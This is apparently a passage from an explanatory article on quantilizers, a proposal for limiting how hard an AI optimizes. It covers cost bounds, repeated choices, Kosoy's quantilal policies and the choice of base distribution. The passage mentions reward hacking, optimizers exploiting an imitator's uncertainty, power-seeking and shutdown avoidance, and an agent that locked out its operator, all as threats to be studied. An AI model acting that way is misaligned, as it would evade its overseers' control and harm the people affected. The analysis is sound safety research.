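and should choose S to make this as large as possible. In the trading example, a maximizer gives the adversary one action with a ratio of 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer spreads its probability over 100 plans with a ratio of 10 each, so the adversary gains nothing by targeting one of them rather than another. For any strategy whose highest ratio is t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t loses no more to the adversary and has at least as much proxy utility. Some quantilizer is therefore always among the designers' best moves.

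*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a mathematical post that credits this result to Taylor and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, recasts it as a claim about what the agent believes. Let V be the true utility function. The agent thinks that U is an incurably corrupted copy of V, and all it knows about the corruption is that the average error under γ is small:

Σ γ(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

Such an agent would be wary of actions that are rare under γ, because a huge error there would barely affect the average. It would also be wary of committing to the single action with the highest U, because the error might be concentrated on that action. The best response to both risks is to sample from the top fraction of γ.

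It is debatable whether designers should plan for the worst case, since nobody is deliberately hiding costs where they will hurt most. One defence of doing so is that a search for high values of U tends to find actions whose U is too high by mistake, so the search works somewhat like an adversary. A contributor to the 2023 forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* offers a version of this defence but isn't happy with it, and would like alternatives based on other kinds of knowledge about the error.

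"Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization" shows how much the answer depends on that knowledge. It replaces the average error with a family of measures, indexed by a number p of at least 1:

(Σ γ(a) · |U(a) − V(a)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε

The larger p is, the more heavily the measure counts large errors on rare actions, so the condition allows fewer of them. The best strategy multiplies γ(a) by (U(a) − b)^(p − 1) for actions that score above some threshold b, drops the others, and rescales the result. As p approaches 1, the multipliers become equal and the strategy becomes a quantilizer, which suits designers who know only that U is nearly right on average. When p = 2, the multiplier is proportional to how far an action's score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 5 in the school-roof example, the multipliers for the sponsor, the auction and the raffle would be in the ratio 7 to 3 to 1. As p grows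 without limit, the condition becomes a guarantee that U is never wrong by more than ε on any action in γ's support, so the agent should just take the highest-scoring action there.

### Targeted impact

In the basic scheme, more optimization always means a weaker guarantee. Taylor's paper suggests a way to improve this tradeoff, which she called targeted impact. According to MIRI's summary, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, but don't require low impact overall. They might then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in costs.

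Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement in Taylor's section on targeted impact came from. The condition at the end of the section looked identical to the one for ordinary quantilizers, so it seemed to lead to the same algorithm. He asked readers for a clearer explanation.

One possible reading is that the sampling rule stays the same and the designers change what they count as a cost. Suppose they want a trading agent to double the value of a fund, which is a large effect. If c covers only what happens to everyone outside the fund, the bound limits harm to outsiders but not the fund's growth. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 would still raise the limit on that harm tenfold, so the change is a net gain only if the extra growth outweighs the added harm. On this reading, Jermyn's broader complaint still applies: a quantilizer is more dangerous than the distribution it samples from to the extent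 that it is more powerful.

### Cutting off the very top

In the 2023 discussion, Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer keeps the most extreme actions if extreme actions are the danger. He asked why it doesn't instead sample between the 90th and the 99th percentile, or simply take the action at the 99th.

A trading agent could discard the ten plans with the highest proxy utility and sample from those ranked 11th to 100th. If the top plan causes the crash, this trimming lowers the expected hidden cost from 10 to 0. But if the 50th plan causes it, the agent now chooses among 90 plans instead of 100, so the chance of a crash rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 90 and the expected hidden cost rises from 10 to about 11. When designers don't know where the hidden costs lie, trimming weakens the guarantee, and losing the top ten plans makes the agent less useful. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile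 is even worse, because it puts all the probability on one plan.

Trimming makes sense for designers who know something about where the risks lie. One reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* says trimming is fine for a single choice if most of the risk comes from freak cases at, say, the 99.99th percentile and an action at the 99th percentile is good enough. Stacking blocks might be such a task. Another reply considers a proxy equal to the true utility plus random noise that is occasionally enormous. The highest scores then come mostly from noise, and the best true results tend to lie somewhat lower. Designers who knew the distributions of the noise and the true utility could calculate the best percentile and take the action there every time, without choosing at random. But the calculated percentile can be sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

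*Would it help to cut off the top few percent* likewise says that trimming would probably make a well-designed system safer, but that this probably couldn't be proved without many extra assumptions about the utility function or the distribution of actions. The first reply raises a further obstacle for tasks such as curing cancer. No ordinary human action would succeed, so the designers want the agent to do something very unlikely under γ, and they cannot also restrict it to likely actions.

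## When the guarantee fails: unbounded benefits and repeated choices

The bound on hidden costs assumes that everything the proxy utility leaves out is harmful or neutral, and that the agent makes only one choice. Many tasks violate at least one of these assumptions.

### When the proxy omits benefits as well as harms

Carey drops the first assumption in what he calls the robust reward problem. An action's true performance is U(a) + I(a). The explicit reward U is the proxy utility, and the implicit reward I is everything else the designers care about, so a negative I is a hidden cost and a positive I is a hidden benefit. The agent doesn't know I, but it has demonstrations of the task, which serve as the base distribution γ. The demonstrations are k-adequate if

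E_γ[I] ≥ −k

Carey then asks which strategy guarantees the highest performance for every I that meets this condition. The answer depends on how good or bad I can be for a single action.

It may seem odd that a possible benefit could weaken a guarantee. It does so because the condition limits only an average, and a benefit in one place can offset a harm in another. Take the school-roof example, with amounts in thousands of dollars and k = 0.5. If hidden effects can only be harmful, asking the sponsor, which has probability 0.05 under γ, can do at most 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 of hidden harm. Now suppose that the auction, the raffle and the bake sale also bring parents together, which is worth 3 and which U ignores. Asking the sponsor could then do 67 of harm, perhaps because the firm insists on advertising in classrooms, and the demonstrations would still be 0.5-adequate:

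0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 67 = −0.5

An agent that always asks the sponsor would raise 40 and do 67 of harm.

**Benefits with a ceiling.** Suppose that I never exceeds some number B. Then B − I(a) is never negative, and the earlier proof applies to it as though it were the hidden cost. Its average is at most B + k under γ, and so at most (B + k)/q under a quantilizer. Rearranging gives

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − B(1 − q)/q

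The last term is new, and it disappears when q = 1. With k still at 0.5, the guaranteed values for the school roof are:

| Largest hidden benefit, B | q = 0.05 | q = 0.15 | q = 0.4 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 23.3 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 11 | 17.7 | 13.5 | 9 |
| 3 | −27 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 10 | −160 | −33.3 | 0 | 9 |

As B rises, the best quantilizer becomes less selective, until at B = 10 the designers should copy the typical parent. Carey extends Taylor's optimality theorem to this case, showing that for any finite B, no strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer, if copying γ counts as a quantilizer.

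This case suits tasks in which the proxy includes nearly everything good. In the pinball game Carey used as a test, U is the score and omits only a penalty for a trick the designer dislikes, so I is never above zero. A program that looks for tax deductions is similar, since the client wants the money and U mainly omits legal risks. Research fits less well. A quantilizer that ranks projects by expected citations might discard the odd-looking project that would have led to a new antibiotic. If human scientists occasionally choose such projects and the quantilizer never does, the world loses a large benefit that U doesn't measure.

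Suppose instead that hidden benefits have no limit but no action can do more than L of hidden harm, so that I(a) ≥ −L. A maximizer is guaranteed at least its highest U minus L, and an agent that copies γ is guaranteed at least E_γ[U] − k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two values.

Quantilizers do worse here because they discard actions whose benefits can offset harm in γ's average. In the worst case, every action the quantilizer keeps does the full harm L, while a discarded action has a benefit large enough to hold γ's average at −k. The quantilizer then guarantees only E_Q[U] − L. A maximizer guarantees more, because the same L is subtracted from a higher U. For the school roof with L = 6, the maximizer guarantees 34, a 0.15-quantilizer guarantees 20.7, and copying γ guarantees 9. With L = 35, the figures are 5, −8.3 and 9. The best choice switches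 from maximizing to copying at L = 31, and the quantilizer is not the best choice at any L.

When a chemist uses a program to choose the next compound to test in a sealed laboratory, a bad choice may waste only a week and some materials, while a compound might prove valuable for reasons its predicted score missed. The chemist can then safely test the compound with the highest score.

Many current tasks probably have such a floor. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most earlier examples of reward hacking were benign and that designers could typically fix the objective. But they also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions; the danger comes from extraordinary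 competence. A floor that holds for a weak system may therefore not hold for a stronger one that replaces it.

If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, copying γ still guarantees E_γ[U] − k, and Carey proves that every other strategy can do arbitrarily badly. Any other strategy makes some action more likely than it is under γ and another less likely. In the worst case, the first action has a huge hidden harm and the second has a huge hidden benefit, balanced so that they cancel under γ.

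Even a very lenient quantilizer is exposed to this. A 0.8-quantilizer for the school roof lowers the probability of a bake sale from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of asking the sponsor from 0.05 to 0.0625. Suppose a bake sale has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and asking the sponsor a hidden harm of 12,000. For the typical parent these cancel exactly, since 0.6 × 1,000 and 0.05 × 12,000 both equal 600. For the quantilizer, the expected implicit reward is

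0.5 × 1,000 − 0.0625 × 12,000 = −250

In return, the quantilizer gains about 1.1 in expected U. If both hidden effects were ten times larger, they would still cancel for the parent, but the quantilizer would lose 2,500.

A school can ignore this case because no bake sale raises a million dollars. The case better fits a system that runs a large company or advises a government for years, where ordinary decisions about whom to hire or which project to fund can have vast effects, good and bad, that nobody foresees. In its summary of Taylor's paper, MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Copying people remains safe by Carey's measure, but a system that only copies people may work faster than they do without making better choices, which were the reason for adding a utility function.

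These theorems compare strategies by their worst case, so a strategy with no guarantee may still do well. Carey's quantilizers beat maximizers in simulated tasks where the theory gave no guarantee. Some tasks limit both how much benefit and how much harm is possible. Both sets of guarantees then hold, and designers can rely on whichever is higher.

### How small departures compound

Suppose now that the proxy does omit only harms, but the agent makes n choices in a row, each with its own q-quantilizer. Each choice can make an action up to 1/q times likelier than it is under γ, and over a sequence these factors multiply:

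Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ γ(a₁, …, aₙ) / qⁿ

With q = 0.1 and ten choices, a sequence can become 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times likelier.

A simple trading case reaches this limit. A human trader places ten orders, and each one is independently a large sale with probability 0.1. One large sale does no harm, but ten in a row crash the market. The human does this with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a large sale has the highest proxy utility at every step, a 0.1-quantilizer makes one every time and is certain to crash the market, even though a human places each of those orders a tenth of the time. MIRI reported this kind of weakness when it announced the quantilizer, saying that Taylor had shown that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

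The designers can make each choice more lenient. To keep the whole run within a factor of 10, they need qⁿ = 0.1, which leaves very little room for selection in a long run:

| Number of choices | q for each choice | Share of γ discarded each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

Alternatively, the agent can quantilize once, over complete plans. Carey treats multi-step tasks this way. The "action" is a policy for the whole episode, so the single-choice bound applies to everything the agent does in that episode. In the trading case, a 0.1-quantilizer over complete plans would have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing the market.

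Choosing among complete plans also makes better use of the same allowance. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the score for each step is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under γ. The average totals are roughly these:

| Method | Average total score | Most that any sequence's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Copy γ | 5.0 | 1 |
| Quantilize each step at q = 0.79 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Quantilize complete plans at q = 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 |
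| Quantilize each step at q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 10,000,000,000 |

The third method beats the second because it can accept a poor step in a plan that is good overall. However, it is harder to carry out because the agent has to predict how a complete plan will turn out before it starts. If the world responds to the agent's actions, the plan must specify an action for every situation that might arise. A system in continuous use also has no obvious last step. An assistant that works for ten years would have to share a single factor of 10 among all its decisions.

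### Costs that add up and costs that depend on a pattern

Compounding does no damage if each choice has its own hidden cost, unaffected by the other choices. If cᵢ is the cost of the i-th choice, then

E_Q[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c₁ + … + cₙ]

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the single-choice bound applies to each term. The number of choices drops out. Taylor analysed a case of this kind, a series of independent games in which both the utility and the hidden cost add up from game to game.

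Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer writes ten letters to ten different customers, and the hidden harm is that each rude letter loses one customer. On average, it loses at most ten times as many customers as the human letter-writer. Now suppose all ten letters go to one elderly customer and gradually persuade her to hand over her savings. Each letter might look ordinary on its own because the harm comes from the sequence, so a bound on the harm from single letters gives little information about the total harm.

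A sequence's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/qⁿ, and it reaches that limit only if every choice pushes in the same direction. Choices tend to do so when an agent ranks each action by how well it serves one distant goal. A chess program could instead rank its next few moves by how good the resulting position looks to its user, then start again from that position. It might play much better than the user by repeatedly reaching positions that the user would need luck to reach. It would probably still lose to a program that plays only to win, and its play would depend on how well the user judges positions.

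### Kosoy's quantilal policies

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy published a version of quantilization for finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The world is in one of finitely many states, and each state s has a reward R(s). At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward n steps ahead has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

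A reference policy σ takes the place of the base distribution. It might describe how a human operator behaves in each state. Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that an agent following policy π spends in state s, with later steps weighted less as above. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty attached to each state. It is never negative, and its average under σ is at most k. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it has the best guaranteed reward after subtracting the worst such penalty, which means that it maximizes

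Σ Z_π(s) · R(s) − k · max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

This is the quantilizer's game against an adversary, with visits to states instead of actions. Suppose a human driver spends 2 percent of the time in a warehouse's loading bay and a robot spends 30 percent there. The ratio is 15. If no other state has a higher ratio, the robot's guaranteed value is its expected reward minus 15k.

An ordinary quantilizer can sample from the top fraction of a list, but there is no equally simple method here, because the robot can't spend all its time in the states it prefers. It has to travel through others to reach them. Kosoy showed that a quantilal policy always exists, as an ordinary optimal one does, and that with the weights above it also needs to depend only on the current state, not on the history. Unlike an optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random, and it can depend on where the agent starts,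 since the starting point affects which penalties are worst.

Kosoy also showed that if σ depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value converges to a fixed number as λ approaches 1 and the agent gives more weight to the distant future. This is a large improvement on quantilizing each step separately, where the possible damage in the trading case grew tenfold with every order.

Kosoy's first algorithm found a quantilal policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The follow-up, Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), removed the approximation by turning the problem into a linear program, a standard type of optimization in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for every state s and action a, the share of time φ(s, a)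 that the agent spends in s and taking a. The program makes V as large as possible under these conditions:

1. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
2. The time spent in each state t matches the time that flows into it: Σ φ(t, a) = (1 − λ) · P(start in t) + λ · Σ P(t | s, a) · φ(s, a).
3. The agent spends no time in states that σ never visits.
4. For every state s that σ does visit, V is at most the expected reward minus k · Σ φ(s, a) / Z_σ(s).

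The fourth condition covers every penalty the adversary could choose, because the most damaging penalties each fall entirely on a single state. Under the program's solution, the agent in state s takes action a with probability φ(s, a) divided by the total share for s. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,001 unknowns, so in this setting quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

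The guarantee assumes independence, meaning that the penalty for being in a state is the same however the agent got there, and that penalties add up over time. If the trader's state records only today's prices, the model cannot represent a harm that comes from ten sales in a row. The designers can fix this by adding the recent orders to the state. "The first ten orders were all large sales" then becomes a state that σ almost never visits. A policy that always sells visits it ten billion times as often, so that policy's guaranteed value becomes very low.

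But designers can add the relevant history only if they know which patterns matter, and quantilizers were attractive because designers didn't need to know what the hidden cost was. Recording the whole history is safe but rarely practical. Two possible orders at each of 100 steps produce more than 10³⁰ histories, too many for an algorithm whose work grows with the number of states. The method also needs the transition probabilities in advance. Kosoy left for later work environments that the agent must learn about or can only partly observe.

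## The choice of base distribution

Every guarantee so far limits the expected harm from a quantilizer to a multiple of the harm expected from sampling γ directly, so the quantilizer's safety depends on the distribution its designers choose. According to Taylor and colleagues, the main problem with quantilizers is that it is hard to define a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 percent will also usually solve the task.

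Suppose γ assigns total probability s to actions that solve the task. A quantilizer can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so its chance of success is at most s/q. To succeed nearly every time, it needs a q of about s or less, and the limit on its hidden costs is then at least 1/s times the hidden costs of γ. The next table uses invented values of s. Its last column assumes the designers want to guarantee a risk of disaster below one in a thousand.

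| Task | s | q needed | Growth of the cost limit | Most probability γ may give to disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an advertisement that doubles a shop's sales | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 100 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Design a much better battery | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Cure a cancer | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Nobody can confirm the last figure by watching people work, because someone who made one decision every second would need about 32 million years to make 10¹⁵ of them.

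Rare solutions are tolerable if disasters that score equally well are much rarer. Suppose instead that safe cures have probability 10⁻¹² under γ, while plans that cut cancer deaths by killing the patients some other way have probability 10⁻¹⁰ and score slightly higher. A quantilizer strict enough to exclude ordinary failures will then choose a harmful plan at least 99 times in 100. The designers need a different γ or a better proxy, because the harmful plans are at least a hundred times as likely as the cures whatever the value of q.

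Another option is to divide the task into steps. If a cure takes twelve steps, and actions sampled from γ get each step right one time in ten, the agent can use q = 0.1 at each step. As with any series of choices, this limits the increase in the cost bound to a factor of 10 only if each step has its own hidden cost. The proxy must also measure progress at every step, which is difficult in medical research.

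### The price in bits

With q = 10⁻¹², the agent has log₂(10¹²), or about 40, bits of choice, as much information as five characters of plain text. One argument against quantilizers uses this count to compare a quantilizer with an agent that searches perfectly but has to describe its chosen strategy in n bits. Give or take a few bits, that agent achieves the same proxy utility as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ.

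The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from γ. About one in 2ⁿ strategies belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can specify it by its position on the list, which takes about n bits. The quantilizer can match the optimizer if γ favours strategies with short descriptions, so that every n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more. The best n-bit strategy is then probable enough to fill the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so the quantilizer must choose that strategy or one at least as good.

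Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea. If a quantilizer is just another way of doing this, it would seem to fail for the same reasons.

However, the two agents match in proxy utility but not in hidden cost. In the trading example, one of the 1,000 plans crashes the market. An optimizer with a little over three bits can choose among ten messages. If the messages stand for ten plans drawn at random from γ, the crash plan is among them about 1 percent of the time, which is also the risk from a 0.1-quantilizer. But if someone has fixed the meanings in advance and one message means "crash the market", the optimizer sends it every time. The number of bits measures how many options an agent has, but the danger depends on what those options are. The argument therefore succeeds against a quantilizer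 whose γ carries no information about safety, but against one with a well-chosen γ it only restates the tradeoff in the table above.

### Top fractions with no safe action

Whether any q works depends on how proxy utility and hidden cost go together near the top of the ranking. In a favourable case, γ consists mostly of ordinary plans with a modest score, along with a few better plans that are still harmless and a very few that score highest and do great damage. Let the ordinary plans have probability 0.99 and U = 10, the better ones probability 0.0099 and U = 50, and the damaging ones probability 0.0001, U = 100 and a hidden cost of 1,000:

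| q | Average U | Chance of a damaging plan | Average U − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.0001 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 0.0002 | 10.6 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 0.01 | 40.5 |
| 0.001 | 55 | 0.1 | −45 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 | −900 |

The agent does only slightly better than γ at q = 0.5, and every plan it might choose at q = 0.0001 is damaging. Quantilizing works well only in a range between these values, and the designers don't know where that range lies because they can't observe c.

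If the middle group's plans were ordinary ones instead, high scores would come only with high costs, and every q below 1 would do worse than copying γ. The problem in this case is mainly the proxy, since anything that selects for it will do badly.

A different design might choose at random among actions that score within, say, 10 percent of the maximum. This agent is less likely to choose a mediocre plan, but more likely to have only damaging plans to choose from. In the table's example, it would choose a damaging plan every time.

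Designers can improve the odds of a safe plan by changing the task. If they want one paperclip, they can cap the utility at one paperclip and leave steel wire, simple machinery and a pair of robot arms within the agent's reach. At least one safe plan then scores close to the cap, and many small variations on it probably do too, so safe plans should make up much of the top group. Sampling from everything close to the maximum also becomes more reasonable, because the designers know the maximum from the cap. They still have to predict that a safe plan exists. People can do this for a paperclip because they could make one themselves with the same equipment, but nobody can yet lay out such equipment for a cure.

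### Human actions

Demski and Garrabrant ask in *Embedded Agency* where trusted distributions come from. The usual answer, which MIRI also gives, is to base them on human behaviour, so that bizarre plans are rare without anyone having to list them.

A good enough model of one person in one situation may predict a single action almost with certainty, which leaves a quantilizer little to choose from. If γ gives the usual action a probability of 0.99, a 0.1-quantilizer still takes it at least 90 percent of the time. If the model is poor, the probabilities of the other actions may reflect the model's errors more than the person's options.

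A possible reply is that people often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the resulting actions. They might reorder the options, or ask what the person would do after thinking of a random word. Some variations are poor choices, such as making the room slightly warmer when the decision is whether to wear a jacket. Sampling from many people, as with the typical parent in the school-roof example, avoids the artificial variation but brings in careless and malicious people.

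Past behaviour also comes from people who had only human abilities. A bank clerk who has never ruined a customer may never have been able to. If an AI system can move money between thousands of accounts in a second, the base distribution γ has to describe what the clerk would do with that ability, and the clerk's record contains no examples of it.

### Learned imitations

γ would probably be a model trained on examples of human behaviour, such as a language model. Quantilizing would then depend on robust human imitation, the second topic of the 2016 agenda. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether imitation could extend to work such as designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be much harder than learning to do the engineering directly.

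*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers training a system that imitates humans against a second system that tries to tell its answers from a human's. The imitator is only as good as the second system. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

An imperfect imitation of a human can be useless as γ even when people and machines are both good at the task. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a mathematical post on combining imitation with maximizing, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle. A human and an AI can each solve it, but the AI cannot solve it the way the human does. When the AI imitates the human, it fills in the grid in a human-looking way and usually gets it wrong. If the human succeeds nine times in ten and the imitation once in a million, a quantilizer could succeed every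 time at q = 0.9 with the real human as γ, but would need q = 10⁻⁶ with the imitation.

Overestimating the probability of a harmful action threatens safety. Suppose a trusted clerk would never delete the company's records, but a model of the clerk gives deletion a probability of one in a million. The model is very accurate by ordinary standards. But if deletion has the highest proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ deletes the records every time. Its guarantee holds relative to the model, not the clerk.

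*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such errors are to be expected. Training teaches an imitator to give a high probability to what the demonstrator does. It does much less to ensure a low probability for what the demonstrator would never do, especially in new situations, where a sensible imitator should be unsure. An optimizer can exploit that uncertainty.

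Their proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and starts by giving more weight to shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves a model's weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator, and pick an event that has never happened.
2. Build a second model that behaves identically until the event occurs and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
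3. The second model's program is longer by at most Δ bits, enough to describe the reward, the event and a search for the policy. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first model's.
4. Before the event the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can separate them.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator still gives at least about 2^(−Δ) of its weight to near-maximal behaviour, even if the real demonstrator would never act that way.

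Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for agents limited by KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another on average, and described quantilization as closely related. Their reasoning appears to carry over to quantilizers. If q is 2^(−Δ) or less, the near-maximal policy stays within the quantilizer's cap on probability ratios. No strategy within that cap scores higher than the quantilizer, so a quantilizer over complete policies must also earn nearly the maximum reward.

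How much this matters depends on Δ. At 30 bits, 2^(−Δ) is about one in a billion, well within range of the quantilizer that has to cure cancer at q = 10⁻¹². At 200 bits, it is below 10⁻⁶⁰, far out of reach for a single choice at that q. But an agent that makes 61 choices in a row at q = 0.1 can raise a sequence's probability by a factor of 10⁶¹, enough to bring it within range.

More training data helps very little. As an agent's history grows, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to companies developing self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also trained an agent whose imitator was the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They called the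 results bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that optimizers amplify an imitator's uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that near-maximal policies are simple in practice, which the theorem also requires.

As a remedy, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) proposes an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. Its requests rapidly become less frequent as it learns. Taylor and colleagues had discussed a similar rule for classifiers, called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, answers only if they all agree, and otherwise passes the question to a person. If the clerk's imitator did this, it would ask about a doubtful action instead of giving it a small probability that a quantilizer could multiply.

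The 2022 imitator requires too much computation to run exactly, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal. It would also do more for safety than for usefulness. If the task is to find a new cure, which by definition the demonstrator hasn't shown, the imitator may ask the demonstrator how to find it.

### Doing nothing

Yudkowsky's account of quantilizers on Arbital defines the base distribution, γ, without a model of people. The agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing (a null action), and γ is the resulting distribution over outcomes. The agent then tries to bring about a random outcome from the top 1 percent and avoids narrowing the future any further.

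Yudkowsky worries that good long-run outcomes may be very improbable under the status quo. Suppose a disease has a one in a thousand chance of disappearing within thirty years if the agent does nothing. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise that chance to 10 percent at most. Even if it had identified a harmless way to eradicate the disease, it would leave the disease in place at least 90 percent of the time.

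A quantilizer limits how much it can raise any outcome's probability because its designers cannot tell in advance which improbable outcomes are good. This limit applies to cures as well as catastrophes. The 2016 agenda's focus on limited tasks is a partial answer, since a task-directed system doesn't have to secure a good long-run future by itself. But small tasks can be improbable too. If nobody plans to paint a particular car, the chance that it turns pink this afternoon may be one in a million, and the agent needs q = 10⁻⁶ to paint it reliably. For deliberate work, a base distribution drawn from a person trying to do the task is more useful than one that assumes nobody is trying.

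### A uniform distribution

The simplest γ is a uniform distribution, which gives every available action the same probability. It needs no data, but it contains no information about which actions are useful or safe. If γ gave equal probability to every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms, even the top 1 percent would consist almost entirely of worthless arrangements. A uniform distribution also depends on how the designers list the actions. If they list "press the button" once for each finger, they make pressing it ten times as likely.

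*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a result for quantilizers with a uniform γ that is similar to its result for satisficers, discussed earlier. The agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Let A and B be two groups of these lotteries. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each turn A into a part of B while leaving the other copies and the full set of lotteries unchanged.

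The theorem then applies to any utility function and all the variants made by reassigning its values among the outcomes. For every q, the variants that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one.

In the video game Pac-Man, let A be immediate death to a ghost and let B contain two outcomes that require staying alive, eating a cherry and eating an apple. B contains two copies of A. Assign the values 10, 5 and 0 in all six orders, as in the satisficer example. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer picks the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second best one-third of the time:

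| Value of death | Number of orders | Chance of death | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Survival is more likely than death in four of the six orders and less likely in two, which gives the ratio of 2 that the theorem requires. Averaged over all six orders, the chance of survival is two-thirds at every value of q, including q = 1. The tendency toward survival is therefore already present in γ, which gives survival two-thirds of its probability because two of the three outcomes require it. In a realistic setting, an agent that avoids shutdown or acquires resources can reach far more outcomes than one that doesn't, so the tendency may be much stronger.

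This doesn't contradict Taylor's bound. If the base distribution γ describes the actions of people who let others overrule them, seizing control is very rare under γ, and a quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely, whatever its utility function. The theorem for quantilizers assumes a uniform γ, so it doesn't cover this case.

The claim that most utility functions favor power-seeking counts every reassignment of values equally, but designers choose values deliberately and might give shutdown a high one. Power-seeking here means keeping options open, which is sometimes harmless, as when a mapping robot avoids driving off a cliff. The result is good evidence against a uniform base distribution γ, but weak evidence against quantilizers in general.

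### Weighting by impact

An impact measure could supply the knowledge that a uniform distribution lacks. If I(a) is the measured impact of action a, the designers might set

γ(a) = e^(−I(a)) / Σ e^(−I(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. With three plans whose impacts are 1, 3 and 20, γ gives the third a probability of about five in a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it with a probability of at most five in a hundred million, and the designers wouldn't need a model of human behaviour.

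The method has to account for the number of actions as well as their impact. If there are a billion different plans of impact 20 instead of one, together they make up more than 80 percent of the probability in γ. A steeper penalty would fix this example, but large, complicated plans tend to outnumber small ones, and the designers may not know by how much.

Unlike the house-builder that locked out its operator, a quantilizer with this γ has no incentive to search for the lowest possible impact. It samples from a range of low-impact plans that score well on the task. But if the impact measure I leaves out some kind of harm, γ does not make plans that cause it any less likely. Curing cancer also has a very large impact by almost any measure, so a γ that makes large effects rare makes the cure rare too.

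### Estimating γ's cost and setting q

Whatever γ they choose, designers must estimate how much harm it does. The rule in *Embedded Agency* takes two numbers: a limit k on the average error under γ, and the largest average overestimate r that the designers will accept. They then set

q = k / r

With k = 0.5 and r = 10, q is 0.05. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate k or choose r.

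For common kinds of harm, designers can use records to estimate roughly how often γ leads to disaster. If 3,000 past decisions drawn from γ include no disaster, they can be about 95 percent confident that γ's disaster rate is below one in a thousand. At q = 0.05, the quantilizer's disaster rate could still be as high as one in fifty. To bring this upper limit down to one in a million, they would need 60 million decisions without a disaster.

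Demski and Garrabrant also compare r to a knob that seems to improve performance as designers turn it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. The earlier table of ordinary, better and damaging plans shows how this could happen. Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 raises the average proxy utility from 50.5 to 55 but lowers the average true value from 40.5 to −45. At q = 0.001, a damaging plan comes up once in ten uses on average, so a trial of five uses has a 59 percent chance of including none. Designers can avoid tuning q to such trials by setting it from k and r beforehand, but if their estimate of k is ten times too low, the real limit on harm will be ten times higher than they intended.

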